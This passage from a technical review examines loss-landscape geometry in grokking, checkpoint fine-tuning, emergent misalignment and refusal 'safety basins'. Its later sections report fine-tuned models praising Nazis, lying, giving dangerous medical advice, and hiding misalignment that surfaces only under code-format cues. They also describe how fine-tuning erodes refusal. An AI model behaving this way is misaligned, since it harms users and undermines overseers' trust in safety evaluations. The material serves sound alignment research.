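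The speed-up is consistent with both accounts, since such swaps could push a network over a barrier or move it along a channel faster. Measuring the waiting time at several noise strengths would better distinguish them. If the network is behind a barrier, the waiting time should grow exponentially as the noise weakens and become infinite without noise. If the network is in a channel, the waiting time should level off at a finite value, as the noise-free runs suggest.

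### Room around a memorised solution

Even without a barrier, the loss landscape around a memorised solution may be very different from that around a generalising one. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons that square their input on addition modulo 53. Throughout training, they estimated the local learning coefficient, which is lower when more of the volume around a solution has low loss. Averaged over 100 random starts, the coefficient peaked after the network had memorised the training data, then fell as test accuracy rose, even though it was calculated from training data alone. This agrees with the entropy map, where generalising weights occupy a larger volume.

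The formulas in the same paper do not predict that fall. For this network, they give at most 27,136 for a memorised solution and 80,896 for a typical generalising one. The first figure excludes the hidden weights, which are assumed to be frozen, so the two are not comparable. Cullen and colleagues point out that the second would be lower if the solution used fewer distinct neurons, though it would fall below the first only with fewer than about 344 of the 1,024. Yet they also found that the final coefficient grew in proportion to the number of neurons, which they take as a sign that the extra neurons are not redundant. The evidence for a lower coefficient after grokking therefore comes from the measured curves. The coefficient followed the total curvature closely until the network had generalised, after which the curvature rose while the coefficient kept falling.

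A coefficient describes the neighbourhood of one network. Opus and Lu compared networks trained from separate random starts, as physicists compare independent copies of a spin glass. During the plateau, two memorising networks gave the same answer on only 2.3% of the test pairs, so they had found different functions that agreed on the training data. After grokking, they gave the same answer on every test pair.

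The study's main question was whether the overlaps between the networks' weights also changed. Their spread increased 5.6-fold at grokking, from 0.0044 to 0.0247. But the program had to put the neurons of two networks in matching order before comparing them, and it moved the weights without moving the corresponding biases (the constants added to each neuron's input), so the reordered network computed a different function. The calculation also did not reach the numerical precision required by Opus and Lu's preregistered plan, and the formal outcome was "undetermined". The wider spread could be real or come from the faulty reordering.

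The published method that they consider closest to theirs measures how much low-loss weight space surrounds a single solution. Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, estimated this local entropy for networks of about 2,500 weights that fitted all of their 512 training examples. They averaged exp(−100 × loss), which corresponds to a temperature of 0.01, over all weight settings at a given distance from the solution, and took the logarithm.

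Almost all directions lead to a high loss, so a plain average over random directions would miss the few that lead to a low one. Sequential Monte Carlo starts with 512 random directions and gives the loss a little more influence at each stage. Directions that lead to a low loss gain weight, and when a few begin to dominate, the program copies them and drops poor ones. It then shifts each direction slightly at random so that the copies spread out. Multiplying the average weight factors from all the stages gives the final estimate. On a perceptron whose local entropy was known from a separate calculation, the estimates approached the right curve as the number of the perceptron's weights grew from 40 to 320.

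Bae and Jeong varied how thoroughly the two labels were mixed among neighbouring examples. The more mixed they were, the faster the low-loss volume shrank close to the solution. Farther out, it shrank more slowly, and at a similar rate for all the artificial datasets. At a distance of 1 (measured as the typical change in each weight), the remaining low-loss networks classified about 93% of the training examples correctly when the labels formed large patches, but only 60% when they were most mixed. Handwritten digits showed the same trend, and random labels made it stronger. The shrinkage divided by the distance increased with distance, which cannot happen with a fixed curvature, so the curvature at the solution could not explain the pattern.

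A network can fit random labels only by memorising them, so these results suggest that memorised solutions have little room around them and would be damaged more by a displacement of a given size. However, the results compare solutions for different datasets, while in grokking both solutions fit the same data, a case Bae and Jeong did not study. Measuring local entropy before and after the jump in test accuracy, in the same run, would show whether the memorised solution has less room around it.

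## Pretraining checkpoints: free energy, sensitivity and the effect of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the training examples, unlike grokking, in which the solution changes while the examples stay the same. Developers often have several checkpoints to start from, because they save copies of the weights during long pretraining runs. A measurement that predicted the result of fine-tuning from each checkpoint would help them choose. Researchers have tried estimating a free energy, and they have also tried adding random noise to the weights and recording how much the loss rises.

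### Counting good weights for the next task

Munn and Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, start from the idea that a checkpoint suits a new task if many nearby settings of the weights do that task well. For a checkpoint w* and a new task with m examples, they define the downstream free energy as

F₁(w*) = −ln ∫ exp(−m K₁(w)) φ(w) dw,

where K₁ is the loss on the new task, measured from its lowest possible value, and φ is a prior over the weights. The integral covers a small ball around w*. Settings with a loss well below 1/m count almost fully and those far above it hardly count, so the integral is roughly the volume of good weights near the checkpoint. For large m, F₁ is close to mK₁ + λ₁ ln m, the expansion from singular learning theory, with K₁ taken at the best point in the ball.

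A developer may not have the new data yet. Munn and Wei therefore define a pretraining free energy F₀, which is the same integral with the old training loss and an adjustable temperature. To justify the substitution, they prove that

K₁ + λ₁ (ln m)/m ≤ M K₀ + D + λ₀ (ln m)/m.

The left side is the downstream free energy per example, without its smaller terms. On the right, K₀ and λ₀ are the loss and the local learning coefficient on the old task. M is the largest factor by which any example is more common in the new data than in the old, and D measures how much the right answers to the same input differ between the two tasks. The bound assumes that the checkpoint is a minimum of the old loss, M is finite, and λ₁ does not exceed λ₀. If the old data contain only horses and the new data only cars, M is infinite and the bound is useless.

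The bound can be lower for a checkpoint with a higher pretraining loss. Suppose checkpoint A has a pretraining loss 0.01 lower than checkpoint B's, but a λ₀ that is 10 higher. B then has the lower bound up to about 4,200 new examples if M = 2, but only up to about 650 if M = 10. A lower upper bound does not guarantee a lower free energy, so the theorem makes F₀ only a reasonable guess at the best checkpoint.

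### Transfer between image classes

Munn and Wei tested the guess on ResNet-18, an image classifier. They pretrained it on 64 classes of small photographs from the CIFAR-FS dataset, varying the learning rate, batch size or momentum, which gave 85 checkpoints. To estimate F₀, they ran Langevin dynamics near each checkpoint and averaged the total loss over the samples. This is the usual estimate of λ without subtracting the loss at w*. With 38,400 images, the temperature is about 0.00027.

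They then gave each network a new last layer and fine-tuned it for 100 steps on 20 other classes, with a much lower learning rate for the old layers than for the new one. A second test used only five classes at a time, with five training images per class. The table gives the correlation between each pretraining measure and accuracy on the new classes.

| Measure before fine-tuning | All 20 classes | Five images per class |
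|---|---|---|
| Free energy | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Geometric complexity (how sharply the network's features vary with its input) | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Neural collapse (how tightly the features of each class cluster) | −0.63 | −0.19 |

Free energy did far better than the other measures when new data were scarce, but only slightly better than geometric complexity with all 20 classes. Lower free energy also tended to go with better transfer in a VGG-16 network trained on a different image collection, mini-ImageNet.

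Pretraining noise could also explain these correlations. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all raise the effective temperature of pretraining, so the 85 checkpoints differ mainly in how much noise they were trained with. Anything else that this noise changes would also correlate with transfer. A better test would compare checkpoints trained with the same noise but with different free energies. The experiments also fall outside the theorem, strictly speaking, because none of the 20 new classes appears among the 64 old ones, so M is infinite, as it is for horses and cars. Munn and Wei rely instead on the old data being much more varied than the new.

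They have no results for language models, and they expect sampling to be difficult at tens of billions of weights. Ji and colleagues had trouble with a similar estimator at one billion weights, which suggests that the difficulty starts in smaller models.

### Overtrained language models

The evidence on language models comes mostly from the simpler measurement. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions, using the learning rate that worked best for that checkpoint. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science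 questions. Overall, it did about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, though the drops were small. They did not find it in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens.

To look for the cause, they pretrained small models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added Gaussian noise to the weights, scaled to the spread of the weights before training. Noise of a given size raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) more in models with longer pretraining. As pretraining got longer, the perplexity of the noisy models first fell because the models themselves were improving, then rose because the damage from noise grew faster than the improvement. The rise began earlier with stronger noise. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. Choosing the best learning rate for each model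 removed this pattern on some tasks but not on others.

Heating raises the average loss by the same amount in every curved direction. Adding noise once instead moves the weights equally far in all directions, so the average loss rises by half the variance of the noise times the sum of the curvatures. That rise is a hundred times as large in narrow basin A as in wide basin B, although both have the same heat capacity. Adding noise once is therefore more useful than heating for predicting the damage from a displacement, even though it is a cruder test.

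### Too many tokens, or too much cooling?

Springer and colleagues explain the growing sensitivity with a two-layer network whose layers only multiply and add. Such a network learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But the feature needs sizeable weights in both layers, and these amplify the noise. With d inputs, d outputs and noise of size γ, this adds 2dγ²σ to the loss.

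For d = 100 and γ = 0.05, learning a feature of strength 2 removes 4 from the loss and adds 1, so it is worthwhile. A feature of strength 0.3 removes 0.09 and adds 0.15, so it isn't worth learning. Late in training, only weak features remain to be learned, and learning each one makes the network slightly better but considerably more fragile. Springer and colleagues prove a similar result for fine-tuning when the new task differs enough from the old one. Penalizing movement away from the checkpoint delays the damage but makes the network worse at the new task.

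Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, find the same growth in forgetting but attribute it to the learning rate, which developers usually lower as pretraining goes on. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the weights' displacement from a minimum, along a direction of curvature k, by 1 − ηk, where η is the learning rate, so the displacement grows if k exceeds 2/η. A high learning rate therefore keeps the weights out of sharply curved regions, and cutting it tenfold raises the limit on curvature tenfold. This limit is exact only for plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, but the idea also fits the thermal picture, in which cooling lets the weights settle into narrower basins.

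Two of the models Rofin and colleagues examined, SmolLM3 with 3 billion weights and Apertus with 8 billion, had a constant learning rate for most of pretraining and a lower one only near the end. Sensitivity to Gaussian noise stayed flat during the constant phase and then rose steeply. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation, but token count alone does not easily explain why sensitivity stayed flat for so long.

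The small models in the earlier study all finished training at a learning rate of zero, which was meant to rule out this explanation. It only partly does, because a longer run with the same schedule shape also spends more steps at every low learning rate.

Experiments that change the learning rate schedule support Rofin and colleagues. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 1 and 8 billion weights with and without the final decrease in learning rate. Without it, the larger model's pretraining loss was 0.127 higher than under the best decreasing schedule, but its average score after fine-tuning was 1.1 points higher. The smaller model gained 0.3 points, or 0.7 after 2 trillion tokens. The decreasing schedules led to regions where the sum of the curvatures was two to three times as large. Across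 the smaller models, that sum had a correlation of −0.71 with the score after fine-tuning, though only a few models were compared.

Watts and colleagues also found less forgetting after pretraining with a higher peak learning rate or a shorter final decrease in the learning rate, and both changes made their models less sensitive to Gaussian noise. They then trained OLMo-2-1B for another 50 billion tokens with the method that seeks flat regions. This model started slightly behind a conventionally trained one on general benchmarks, but lost 31% less of its score when they fine-tuned both to the same loss on mathematics. After fine-tuning on music data, it forgot at least as much as the conventional one.

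The quadratic formula that Watts and colleagues use for the damage usually overestimated it, and the overestimate grew with the amount of pretraining. Unlike the formula, the noise test does not require knowing the direction in which the weights move, but it averages over directions that fine-tuning may never take.

Results from image classifiers may not carry over to language models, or vice versa. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that longer pretraining made small vision models more stable against slight disturbances during fine-tuning, but could make the language models OLMo and MultiBERT less stable.

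### Adapting easily is not the same as remembering

Downstream free energy includes only the loss on the new task, so it cannot indicate how much of an old behaviour will survive. Take two checkpoints, P and Q, and let x be the distance moved from either one along a single direction. Fine-tuning can move the weights by at most 1.

At P, the old loss is ½ × 100 × x² and the new loss is ½(x − 0.2)². At Q, the old loss is ½ × 0.1 × x² and the new loss is ½(x − 2)². With 100 examples of each task, a temperature of 1/100 for both free energies and φ = 1, the results are:

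| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream free energy | 1.4 | 54.6 |
| New loss after fine-tuning | 0 | 0.5 |
| Old loss after fine-tuning | 2 | 0.05 |
| Pretraining free energy | 3.7 | 0.2 |

P learns the new task perfectly with a short move, but its old loss rises steeply along the way. Q learns the new task badly and forgets almost nothing. Even if fine-tuning could take Q all the way to x = 2, its old loss would reach only 0.2.

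The pretraining free energy favours Q, which is the wrong choice for the new task. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Munn and Wei, because the right answers differ between the two losses, which makes D large and the bound loose. In this example F₀ is a better guide to remembering the old task than to adapting to the new one, since it measures how much room the old solution has. Whether the same holds in real networks is unknown. Munn and Wei discarded the old last layer and measured accuracy only on the new classes, so they did not test remembering.

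The same split appears in a real model, OLMo-1B. When Springer and colleagues trained its checkpoints to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving the image scores, but scores on PIQA, a text test of everyday physical reasoning, got worse. In the instruction-following experiment, by contrast, both the old and new skills got worse.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) defines plasticity as performance on the new task after fine-tuning, so its results don't show what the models forgot. For a billion-weight model with 140 tokens of pretraining per weight, the standard weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss of the values tried, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. The average score that Yano and colleagues use combines instruction following with general knowledge, so it mixes adapting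 and remembering.

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) plots the loss on the newest task against the losses on earlier stages of training. In models with 135 million weights, mixing some of the later instruction data into pretraining lowered all of these losses, so a developer does not always have to accept worse performance on earlier stages to do better on the newest task.

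The outcome also depends on the fine-tuning method. Rofin and colleagues compared runs that had reached the same loss on the new data and found that those with lower learning rates kept more of the old abilities. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, repeated the OLMo-1B experiment but moved gradually from the old loss to the new one, or kept a fixed share of old text in the mix. Both changes reduced the harm from overtraining. We therefore cannot determine how much a model will forget from a measurement on the checkpoint alone, though we may still be able to use it to rank checkpoints that are fine-tuned the same way.

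The pretraining loss may also become sharper during fine-tuning. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) reports that when OLMo-2 7B trained mostly on mathematics, the loss on general web text was about ten times as sharp as the losses on other tasks.

The noise tests also measure only average loss or changed predictions on general text. They could therefore miss the disappearance of a rare behaviour such as refusal, as could a learning coefficient estimated at a high temperature.

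## Narrow and general misalignment: a learned behaviour that reverts

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that its examples don't cover. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained hidden security flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe it as training on a narrow range of bad behaviour that leads to worse behaviour outside that range.

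To measure the effect, researchers ask the model open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but 6% on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance, as Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

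A model can fit a set of bad medical answers in at least two ways. It can learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or it can become harmful in general. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda trained models of both kinds and compared their stability. They described the work in a 2025 research post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, and a 2026 conference paper, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*.

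### Forcing the narrow solution

Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced the general solution. The model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. The team then mixed in good advice on other subjects, but the general misalignment persisted even when only a sixth of the examples were bad. It reached zero at one bad example to twelve good ones, but at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

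What worked was a penalty on changes outside medicine. For each next token, the original model gives one set of probabilities p and the fine-tuned model another set q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), measures how far apart they are. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the fine-tuned one gives them 50% each, the divergence is 0.37. If the fine-tuned probabilities are 89% and 11%, it is only 0.0005. The team measured this divergence on good and bad advice in other domains and minimised

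loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence in other domains.

In one set-up, the most effective λ was a million. At that weight, a divergence of 0.0005 adds 500 to the loss, so the penalty prevents almost any change outside medicine. Models trained this way gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

The team trained a narrow and a general version of three kinds of add-on, all at layer 24 of a 48-layer model. The simplest was a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. The others were LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32. The narrow solution existed in all three forms, so an inability to represent it can't explain why the model tends to learn the general one.

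With a smaller λ, some models also scored zero on the general questions but had learned the general solution weakly. Multiplying their learned weights by a constant brought out general misalignment. The team excluded these models and compared only those that stayed narrow when scaled up.

### Length, noise and continued training

To test how much each solution needs to change the weights, the team scaled each add-on up and down and recorded the loss on the bad medical advice. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, which was still higher than the general solution's. The general solution also changed the model's predictions about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, on both medical and general questions. It therefore has more effect with a smaller change in the weights.

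It is not obvious why a model that is harmful everywhere should fit *medical* data better. One reader suggested in the comments under the post that a narrow model has to judge whether each question is medical. If it assigns only a 95% probability to that, it gives the bad answer a slightly lower probability, and when it badly misjudges a question, the cross-entropy loss is very high. A model that always gives bad advice avoids the loss from such mistakes. Another reader objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, and the explanation remains a hypothesis.

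The test closest to a temperature adds random noise to the trained weights. It replaces each vector or matrix x by

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where y is random and at right angles to x. If y is as long as x, then x′ has that length too, so the noise turns the weights without making them larger. At ε = 0.5 it turns them by 30° and moves them by 52% of their length. For every kind of add-on and every ε, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one.

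Here ε sets the strength of the noise, as temperature does, but the program adds the noise only once, as in the tests on pretraining checkpoints. The result therefore measures the damage from a single displacement.

The displacement is also proportional to the length of x, so the same ε moves a longer vector further. If a narrow vector is 1.5 times as long as a general one and the loss has the same curvature around both, the narrow vector moves 1.5 times as far and its loss rises 2.25 times as much. Narrow solutions tend to be longer, so part of their apparent fragility may come from their length. Repeating the test at equal distances would separate the effect of length from that of curvature.

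In the last test, the team took the narrow models, removed the penalty and continued training on bad medical advice. The steering vectors and the LoRA adapters all reverted to the general solution. This test changes the loss itself, whereas the scaling and noise tests only measure the existing loss at other weights. The fragile behaviour here is the model's restraint outside medicine, which disappeared even though none of the new training examples contained bad advice on any other subject.

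### Why reverting does not reveal a barrier

The penalty had been holding the weights at the narrow solution. A point that minimises the medical loss plus the penalty need not be a minimum of the medical loss alone, so the narrow solution may not be a metastable state that the weights must cross a ridge to escape.

Let g measure general misalignment, with g = 0 for none and g = 1 for the general solution. Suppose the medical loss is 0.05(1 − g)² and the penalty is 5g². Their sum is smallest at g ≈ 0.01, where the model looks narrow. Without the penalty, the medical loss decreases steadily from there to g = 1, so training moves the weights to the general solution even without noise. Restoring the penalty moves them back. The team also observed that adding the penalty to a model that had already learned the general solution eventually made it narrow.

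The example also reproduces the hidden misalignment at small λ. With a penalty of 0.5g², the minimum is at g ≈ 0.09. Scaling the weights up fivefold would raise g to about 0.45, but only to 0.05 with the stronger penalty.

If a high barrier separated the two solutions, the weights would have stayed at the narrow solution after the penalty was removed, so the reversion is evidence against a high barrier. Minibatch noise or momentum could still have carried the weights over a low one. Training on all the examples at every step, with a small learning rate and no momentum, would show whether a low barrier exists. If the narrow model still reverted, it would lie in the basin of the general solution or of another general solution.

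Nobody seems to have published the loss along a path between the two solutions. A reader of the post asked whether a low-loss tunnel connects them or a high barrier separates them, and Soligo replied that plots of "loss tunnels" might follow. The abstract of the 2026 paper mentions the lower loss and the robustness to perturbation but no path. The team plotted the route of the steering vector during training, which turned back towards the general solution once the penalty was removed. That plot shows the direction of the weights but not the medical loss at each point along the route. If the loss never rose, the reverting run would itself be a path without a barrier.

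A straight path would be even easier to check for steering vectors, since one can mix the two vectors in any proportion and measure the loss each time. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) defines a barrier in a way that suits ends with different losses. The highest loss on the path must exceed the higher of the two end losses, which here is the narrow solution's. For LoRA adapters, a straight path can cross a barrier even between two identical models. Reversing the signs of both matrices in an adapter leaves their product unchanged, but a straight line from the original pair to the reversed pair passes through zero, where the adapter does nothing.

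The narrow and general models share a pretrained starting point, which gives some reason to expect a low-loss path between them. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a shared starting point is the most important condition for such paths between fine-tuned language models. A path of constant loss can still have an entropic barrier, as Di Carlo and colleagues found in image classifiers, but a downward slope in the loss can overcome it.

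The nearest available measurement was made around the original model. Nadaf took the weight changes of three published misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion weights, and extracted eight directions they shared. A loss based on the model's behaviour rose as the square of the distance along these directions (the fitted exponent was 2.001), so none of them was flat. Their total curvature was 6.9 times that of eight random directions.

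On that landscape, noise of a given temperature would typically move the weights only about 40% as far along such a direction as along a random one, so heating the original model would be a poor way to discover that it can become generally misaligned. Fine-tuning makes it generally misaligned because the new loss pushes the weights in that direction, and in a steep direction a short move changes behaviour a lot. This fits the finding that the general solution has more effect for its size. But we can't tell from the curvature around the starting model whether a ridge lies between the two solutions.

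### No temperature favours the narrow solution

Temperature decided which of basins A and B was more probable. If the tests on the medical loss are representative, the general solution is both deeper and wider than the narrow one, so its free energy is lower at every temperature. Weight decay would also favour it, because its norm is smaller.

In June 2026 Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, reported an experiment that comes close to varying the temperature. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using different learning-rate schedules. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, while others raised it again one or more times, which should reheat the weights and let them settle elsewhere. They tested 29 schedules, according to the paper's ICML version.

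They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score. On the original 24 test questions, the largest gap in alignment score was about 17 points out of 100. It shrank to about 4 on 200 general questions and about 2 on 320 questions about harmful topics. The large gap on the small test was therefore probably chance, since it was the most extreme of many comparisons. No schedule produced a clearly better-aligned alternative at the same or lower loss. Across the runs, lower training loss mostly went with worse alignment.

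This agrees with the free-energy argument but adds little evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues counted only solutions that matched or beat another run on training loss. The narrow solutions in the medical experiments had a higher loss than the general ones, so a narrow solution of that kind would not have counted even if a schedule had found it. They also acknowledge that their runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that share the problem. They leave measurements of sharpness to later work, and they tried the schedules on only one model and one dataset.

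Here the more stable solution, general misalignment, is the worse one. Its harmful behaviour carries over to new questions, including medical questions held back from training. Much of the research on flat minima treats stability as desirable because flat solutions often do better on new examples, but a training method that favours wide basins could make general misalignment more likely, though none of these studies tested one.

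Changing the data can reverse the preference. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on another set of bad medical advice. They computed their KL penalty on the medical examples, so it also hindered the narrow behaviour. They also tried adding 5% of harmless examples, selected either at random or because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than an aligned model did. They removed refusals from the examples selected by probability because refusals had made answers less coherent.

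| Fine-tuning on bad medical advice | Misaligned on general questions | Misaligned on medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| KL penalty on the medical examples | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 5% random harmless examples | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| 5% selected harmless examples | 1.5% | 52.4% |

The selected examples raise the loss of the general solution but hardly affect that of the narrow one, so training no longer favours the general one. Each figure comes from a single run. The results look more favourable to mixing than those of Soligo and colleagues, but the models and the added data differed, and a rate of 1.5% would not have met their standard of zero. Kaczér and colleagues also call the KL defence fragile, because very little training without the penalty brings back general misalignment.

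### How robust is the effect itself?

All this assumes that emergent misalignment is a stable phenomenon with a clear general solution. Several 2026 studies reproduce the effect but find that it depends heavily on details of the data.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky ones again. In their first results, just 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. Physicists call such dependence on history hysteresis, and it often means that a barrier is holding a system in its current state.

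The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and this superficial difference produced what had looked like a memory in the weights. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

Rao and colleagues also looked for a phase transition that Turner and colleagues had reported, a sudden turn in the direction of a LoRA adapter's weights as misalignment sets in. They saw one spike near step 200 of the first round, but it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers and did not recur in later rounds. The steering vectors in the research post on narrow misalignment showed no such transition either, and the team behind the post suspects that it occurs in LoRA adapters because an adapter has several parts that learn together. A sharp turn is therefore weak evidence that the weights have crossed from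 one basin to another.

The format of the training examples also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. They also found that the fine-tuned model's answers were less harmful when questions were further from the training examples, as measured by the original model's internal activity. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

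There may be more than one general solution. Soligo and colleagues report that models trained on different harmful datasets converge to the same internal direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues confirmed this for datasets in similar formats. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical-advice direction lowered the rate to 1.3%. "Narrow" and "general" may thus be two points in a range of solutions whose breadth depends on the data. This is another reason to measure the path between them before describing them as two basins.

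A basic control, in which the user requests insecure code for a security course, can also fail. Betley and colleagues found that training on this version caused little broad misalignment. In Nadaf's fine-tuned copies of the 14-billion-weight model, however, it led to 4.5–8.0% misaligned answers, compared with 1.8–5.2% for insecure code without this context, the reverse of the expected order.

These disputes do not overturn the reversion result, which compares narrow and general models trained on the same medical advice, but they limit how far it extends beyond such advice. They also make it risky to draw strong conclusions from a single test score. Dubiński and colleagues show that even a score of zero can be misleading. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the instructions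 asked for answers formatted as Python code, 22.3% were misaligned. In another experiment, models trained on insecure code seemed aligned after further training on 10,000 harmless conversations, yet code-like cues still brought out the misalignment.

The zero scores of the narrow medical models could hide something similar. Scaling up the weights was a useful check, but it used the same questions. Asking questions about money or relationships set in a hospital would test whether the penalty confined the bad behaviour to medical advice or only made it depend on medical words.

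## Refusal in aligned language models: flat in most directions, steep in a few

Most chat models go through safety training, often called alignment, in which they learn to refuse requests for help with crimes or violence. Later fine-tuning can remove this refusal even when none of the new examples is harmful. Random changes to the same models' weights hardly affect refusal unless the changes are large.

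### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights of four open 7- or 8-billion-parameter chat models along random directions. They scaled the direction in each layer to the size of that layer's weights, so a step of 0.25 changes each layer's weights by a quarter of their norm. At each point they counted how many of 80 harmful requests the model answered. Near the original weights, the models refused almost all of them. Further out, the share they answered rose almost all at once.

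The team calls the region of weight space inside the step, where the model refuses, the safety basin. Unlike the basins discussed so far, it is defined by the model's refusals rather than by where training would lead, and there may be nothing to push the weights back if they drift towards its edge.

To compare models, Peng and colleagues define a score called VISAGE. It is the average of

100 − S(α),

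where S(α) is the percentage of harmful requests answered after a step α, and α varies evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. A model that answered nothing up to a step of 0.3 either way, and 60% of requests beyond that, would score 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76. In practice they average over three random directions.

The definition excludes points where S reaches 100. Taken literally, this gives a score of 100 to any basin with vertical walls, where the model goes straight from answering nothing to answering everything, however narrow the basin is. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and leave width to later work, although width seems more relevant to how far fine-tuning can safely go.

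The test of whether the score predicts the effect of fine-tuning covered only two models. LLaMA2-7B-chat scored 85.3 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 scored 73.3 (or 77.4, according to another table in the paper). After fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples, LLaMA2 answered 85.2% of 520 harmful requests and Vicuna answered 89.2%. With a larger set, the figures were 95.4% and 96.7%. The higher-scoring model answered fewer harmful requests in both cases, but two models would come out in that order half the time by chance, and neither still refused many requests.

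The basin depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, as well as on the weights. When the team removed the system prompt, the score of one Mistral model fell from 74.1 to 20.8.

### A cliff or a threshold?

Part of the sharp change in refusals comes from the scoring. Peng and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained certain stock phrases, so nonsense counted as compliance. Along one direction, LLaMA2 produced nonsense at both −0.5 and +0.5. At −0.25, however, it complied in fluent English, so a general breakdown of language does not explain the whole effect.

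Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found similar basins in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and a Mistral model of about the same size. Peng and colleagues had thought the shape was unique to safety, because scores on three knowledge tests changed gradually as the weights moved. Chen and colleagues also found it for mathematics, coding and general knowledge when they marked each written answer right or wrong, but the landscape was smooth when they used the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

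A threshold can make a model's behavior change abruptly even when the underlying probabilities change smoothly. Suppose a model always gives its more probable response, and the log-odds of refusing fall steadily from 5 to −5 as the weights move. The model refuses until the log-odds reach zero and complies from then on, although the landscape has no unusual feature at that point.

Chen and colleagues argue that the basins are more than a threshold effect. They added noise to Qwen2.5-7B and asked the noisy copies for help with a computer crime. All of them refused, though in different words. A threshold effect could also produce this result if the model gave refusing a much higher probability than complying, but gave different wordings of the refusal nearly equal probabilities.

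Even with pass-or-fail scoring, performance does not always collapse abruptly at the edge of a basin. Qwen2.5-7B's coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 when the noise reached 0.003 per weight, then to 0.45 at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006. The half-billion-weight version had no clear basin, while the 32-billion version's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion version's. Abrupt collapse therefore describes fairly large models under pass-or-fail scoring. The probability of refusing would give better early warning than a pass-or-fail score.

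### Typical directions and the worst direction

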